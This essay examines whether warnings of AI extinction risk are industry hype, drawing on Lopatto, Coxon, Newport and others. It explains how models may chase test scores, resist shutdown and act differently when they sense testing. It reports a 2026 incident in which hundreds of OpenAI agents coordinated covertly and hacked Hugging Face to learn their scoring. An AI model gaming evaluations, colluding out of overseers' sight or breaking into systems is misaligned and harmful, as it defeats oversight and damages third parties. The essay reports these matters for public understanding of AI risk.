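Lopatto has described AI hype as marketing since 2023, though she has mostly meant the industry's promises rather than its threats. Whether her argument covers a warning like Coxon's depends on what she is claiming. She might mean that talk of AGI helps companies raise money, that the people talking about it don't believe what they say, or that what they say is false. Each claim needs its own evidence, and readers can easily mistake one for another.

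### What an incentive proves

Lopatto asserts that the talk raises money, and OpenAI's enormous need for capital supports her. She is less consistent about whether the people talking are sincere. In her April column, the forecasters are "hoping" to be right, which suggests they don't think their forecasts are nonsense. In her trial reports, she mocks Musk's fear of AI. After the closing arguments in May, she wrote in *Closing time* (Lopatto, 2026) that "all these fucking liars deserve each other," but she accuses nobody there of faking a belief in AGI. The deceptions she describes concern how people behaved. Musk, for instance, said he didn't lose his temper and then lost it under cross-examination.

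She calls AGI imaginary, which amounts to saying that talk of it is false, but she doesn't discuss whether the kind of machine Musk described would be dangerous if someone built it.

A financial motive can't fill these gaps. A company that makes measles vaccine gains when parents fear measles, and measles is still dangerous. People with a stake can also be sincere, though they can still be wrong. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a program on the future of AI at Cambridge University, suggested to Fortune (2025) that people who are very optimistic about current techniques are more likely to work at the companies using them. If so, their optimism came before their financial stake.

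The incentive argument is much better as a guide to how much to trust testimony. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AGI is near. If Altman would announce it 90 percent of the time when it was near and 80 percent of the time when it wasn't, his announcement should raise her estimate only to 22 percent. Suppose instead that an engineer who would lose money by speaking would say the same thing 40 percent of the time if it were true and 10 percent of the time if it weren't. His statement should raise her estimate from 20 to 50 percent.

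These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the argument's strength and limits. Discounting Altman's claims leaves a reader's estimate roughly where it was before he spoke. It gives her no reason to lower that estimate to zero, and she needs evidence that doesn't depend on his word to change it any further.

AI executives also warn about the technology, which complicates the question. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) recounts that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. In June 2026, as its initial public offering approached, Anthropic urged a slowdown until developers had rigorous safeguards, citing internal data suggesting that AI would soon be able to improve itself without human help. Wright's *Anthropic (Sorta) Calls for Pause on AI Development* (2026) describes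 the company as balancing its reputation for safety against the demands of future shareholders.

A skeptic can treat Anthropic's warning as an advertisement for very powerful software, much as Merchant treats OpenAI's paper on jobs. But if Anthropic had offered reassurance instead, the skeptic could have called that an advertisement for safe software. If the profit motive explains both statements equally well, it can't show which is true.

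### The case for danger

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make an extreme version of the case that AI poses this risk in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, they argue that the major companies are trying to build AI smarter than humans at everything, and that success would end life on Earth. Others think disaster is much less likely but reason similarly.

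The case that advanced AI is dangerous starts with the possibility that companies will build systems that plan, persuade and write software better than people do. People may not be able to stop such systems from doing something harmful, so the systems' goals matter a great deal.

Developers can't write a goal directly into an LLM, so they train it by repeatedly rewarding outputs that score well with human graders or automatic tests. But different goals can earn the same scores. A system that aims to help people and one that aims only at high scores will act alike as long as helping is the best way to score. Their behavior diverges when the second system finds a way to score well without helping, or can tell that nobody is testing it. Almost any goal is also easier for a system to reach if it has more compute and isn't switched off, so it could resist its owners without any malice toward them.

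Competition makes it harder to stop and fix this, because a company that pauses may lose its lead to one that doesn't. *Artificially incautious* (2026) calls it peculiar that inventors panic about their own technology and press ahead anyway. Part of the explanation is money, which Lopatto expected in 2023 to override caution. Her writing about money therefore supports the case that AI is dangerous as well as the case against hype. For example, a long pause would be very expensive for OpenAI because of its commitments to Oracle.

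Any of these steps could fail. LLMs might never become that capable, or developers might catch bad goals while the systems are still weak. Killing everyone would also take far more than disobeying instructions. In the comments on an essay by Cal Newport, one reader complained that nobody explains how software without a body would kill people. Another answered that it could shut off electricity, water and telecommunications, after which most people would starve within months. That would be an unprecedented catastrophe, but not extinction.

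### Warnings from people with less to gain

Some of the best-known warnings come from academics. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, left Google in 2023 and later put the odds of AI causing human extinction within thirty years at roughly 10 to 20 percent, according to the writer Andrew Doyle. Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, signed the 2023 statement too. Neither man needs investors for a chatbot, so Lopatto's reply to Altman doesn't apply to them. Hinton's figure is a personal judgment, though, and nobody can measure that probability. Other academics disagree about what deserves attention, and one whom Fortune interviewed was far more concerned about existing harms, such as discrimination.

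Coxon had seen the work more recently. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building an LLM, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees need six before any stock vests, according to *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an interview for the news site Axios. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. He still holds equity in OpenAI, which might gain value if the interview impressed readers with the power of AI. But he had just accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, which seems unlikely to be an attempt to promote his shares.

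Coxon's colleagues mostly backed him up. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that Anthropic's alignment lead also put the chance of extinction this decade above 10 percent. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and published a plan to keep building.

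All this is strong evidence that people at Anthropic believe what they say. A company about to sell shares to the public would be unlikely to advertise that it has no plan. Some people still suspected that Coxon's post was staged. The journalist who writes the newsletter Obsolete replied that no paid campaign could get 100 million views in a day, and that the AI industry would have a much better image if one could. That is a reasonable answer, although the number of views can't show whether Coxon is right.

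His testimony is weaker evidence about the danger itself. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, and that he was worried about what competition would do later. His most useful firsthand observation is that the models "know when they're being tested," which he called a daily fact of working with them. If so, good behavior in a test is poor evidence of good behavior elsewhere, and one step in the case for danger looks stronger, though this doesn't establish how likely extinction is.

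Other employees have spoken up in larger numbers. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter from more than 1,100 people at AI companies, asked the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at both companies no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop.

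AI company employees often hold stock, so the incentive argument applies to them as well as to Altman. A model too powerful to release sounds valuable, but a company can't sell a model it doesn't release, and slower development would probably delay the payoff from employees' stock.

A better reason for caution about the letter is that the signers didn't reach their views independently. They work at a small number of companies and, if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, many took those jobs because they already expected a great deal from AI. Their 1,100 signatures are therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be. The request was also fairly mild, since people can want a way to slow AI development without expecting a disaster. The Axios report is closer to direct evidence because it concerns how existing models behave, but outsiders can't test those models.

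### What happened at Hugging Face

Skeptics can examine a documented incident as well as testimony. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the machine-learning company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test.

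This looks a lot like the problem with goals described above. OpenAI wanted to measure a skill, and the agents sought information about the score. No executive's forecast is involved, so the incentive argument barely applies. But breaking into a website is a crime human hackers commit all the time, and it doesn't show that such agents could overpower a government.

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport blames the people who ran the test. He says OpenAI took a common technology, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran it with poor containment. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the interstate and hoping that one avoids crashing long enough to win a navigation challenge. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" from labs that carry on like this.

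Newport is probably right about the negligence, but that doesn't make the agents' behavior less worrying. Careless people set up the test, and the agents did something nobody had asked for. He also thinks OpenAI was reckless because it was racing toward superintelligence, so he accepts much of what the other side says about competition.

His main disagreement is about capability. He writes that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines, that they may be impossible, and that making LLMs bigger won't be nearly enough. He considers the idea that AI will solve this by programming better versions of itself a trope that futurists have peddled since the 1960s.

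One of Newport's readers objected that the best models had gone from scoring about 2 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a hard reasoning test, to solving it completely within the year. Another replied that such tests measure contained knowledge rather than raw intelligence. The objection seems stronger to the extent that Newport's argument relies on nobody having a design for superintelligence. As Agüera y Arcas pointed out, nobody had a design for many of the things LLMs already do, so the lack of a design for superintelligence is only mildly reassuring.

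### Distraction, power and regulation

Other critics worry about how talk of doom affects politics. Natasha Lennard argued in The Intercept in September 2026 that it distracts people from the harms AI is causing now. Hanna and Bender make a similar argument about talk of AGI, whether as a promise or a threat. They point to Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who said that AI's emissions weren't worth worrying about because AGI would solve climate change. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* also argues that the promise of imminent AGI skews debates about how AI is affecting society.

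Schmidt's remark illustrates the problem well, because he used an imagined machine to excuse real pollution. But Lopatto's complaint is about where attention goes, and a danger can distract people and still be real. Some remedies also address both present and future harms. Better containment of agents, for instance, would have protected Hugging Face whether or not superintelligence ever arrives.

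James O'Sullivan argued in Noema in December 2025 that doom talk concentrates power. This could happen because a government that thinks a technology could end the world may want only a few large companies to handle it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made a related charge against Amodei. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed mandatory outside testing for the leading labs, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture," according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026), meaning that an industry bends the rules that govern it to its own advantage, often to keep competitors out.

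Sacks has a point about testing, which a rich company can afford more easily than a startup. The waiting period fits his explanation less well, because it would burden the leading companies most, including Anthropic.

The industry's political spending also fits badly with the charge that doom talk is an industry scheme to win regulation. Obsolete reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that spends millions against candidates who want to regulate AI. OpenAI says he gave the money in a personal capacity. Someone from Andreessen's firm took part in the early conversations behind the fund. Anyone who distrusts warnings about AI because of the speaker's investments should also distrust the fund's campaign against regulation.

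Two investigators, Taylor Lorenz and Tyler Johnston, connected the fund's sister organization to two X accounts, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer," which posted violent rhetoric against AI. If Lorenz and Johnston are right, some doom talk really was a marketing stunt, run by opponents of regulation.

Lopatto's conclusion about AGI is closest to Newport's about superintelligence, but they differ about motives. Lopatto usually looks first at financial motives. Newport considered whether OpenAI had chased a good hacking score because it hoped to go public, but conversations with people connected to the labs convinced him that futurist beliefs drive much of the labs' irresponsible behavior.

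Lopatto's choice of subjects is closer to Lennard's. Her Oracle article covers lawsuits by people who say ChatGPT encouraged their relatives to kill themselves, and a planned data center in New Mexico that would emit more greenhouse gases than the state's two largest cities combined. But she doesn't argue there that talk of extinction distracts from these harms, and she takes no position on regulatory capture.

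Lopatto published *Closing time* two months before the Hugging Face attack and four months before Coxon resigned, so neither it nor her spring articles show what she thinks of those events. Coxon does share the worry about competition that she raised in 2023. He told Mills that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."
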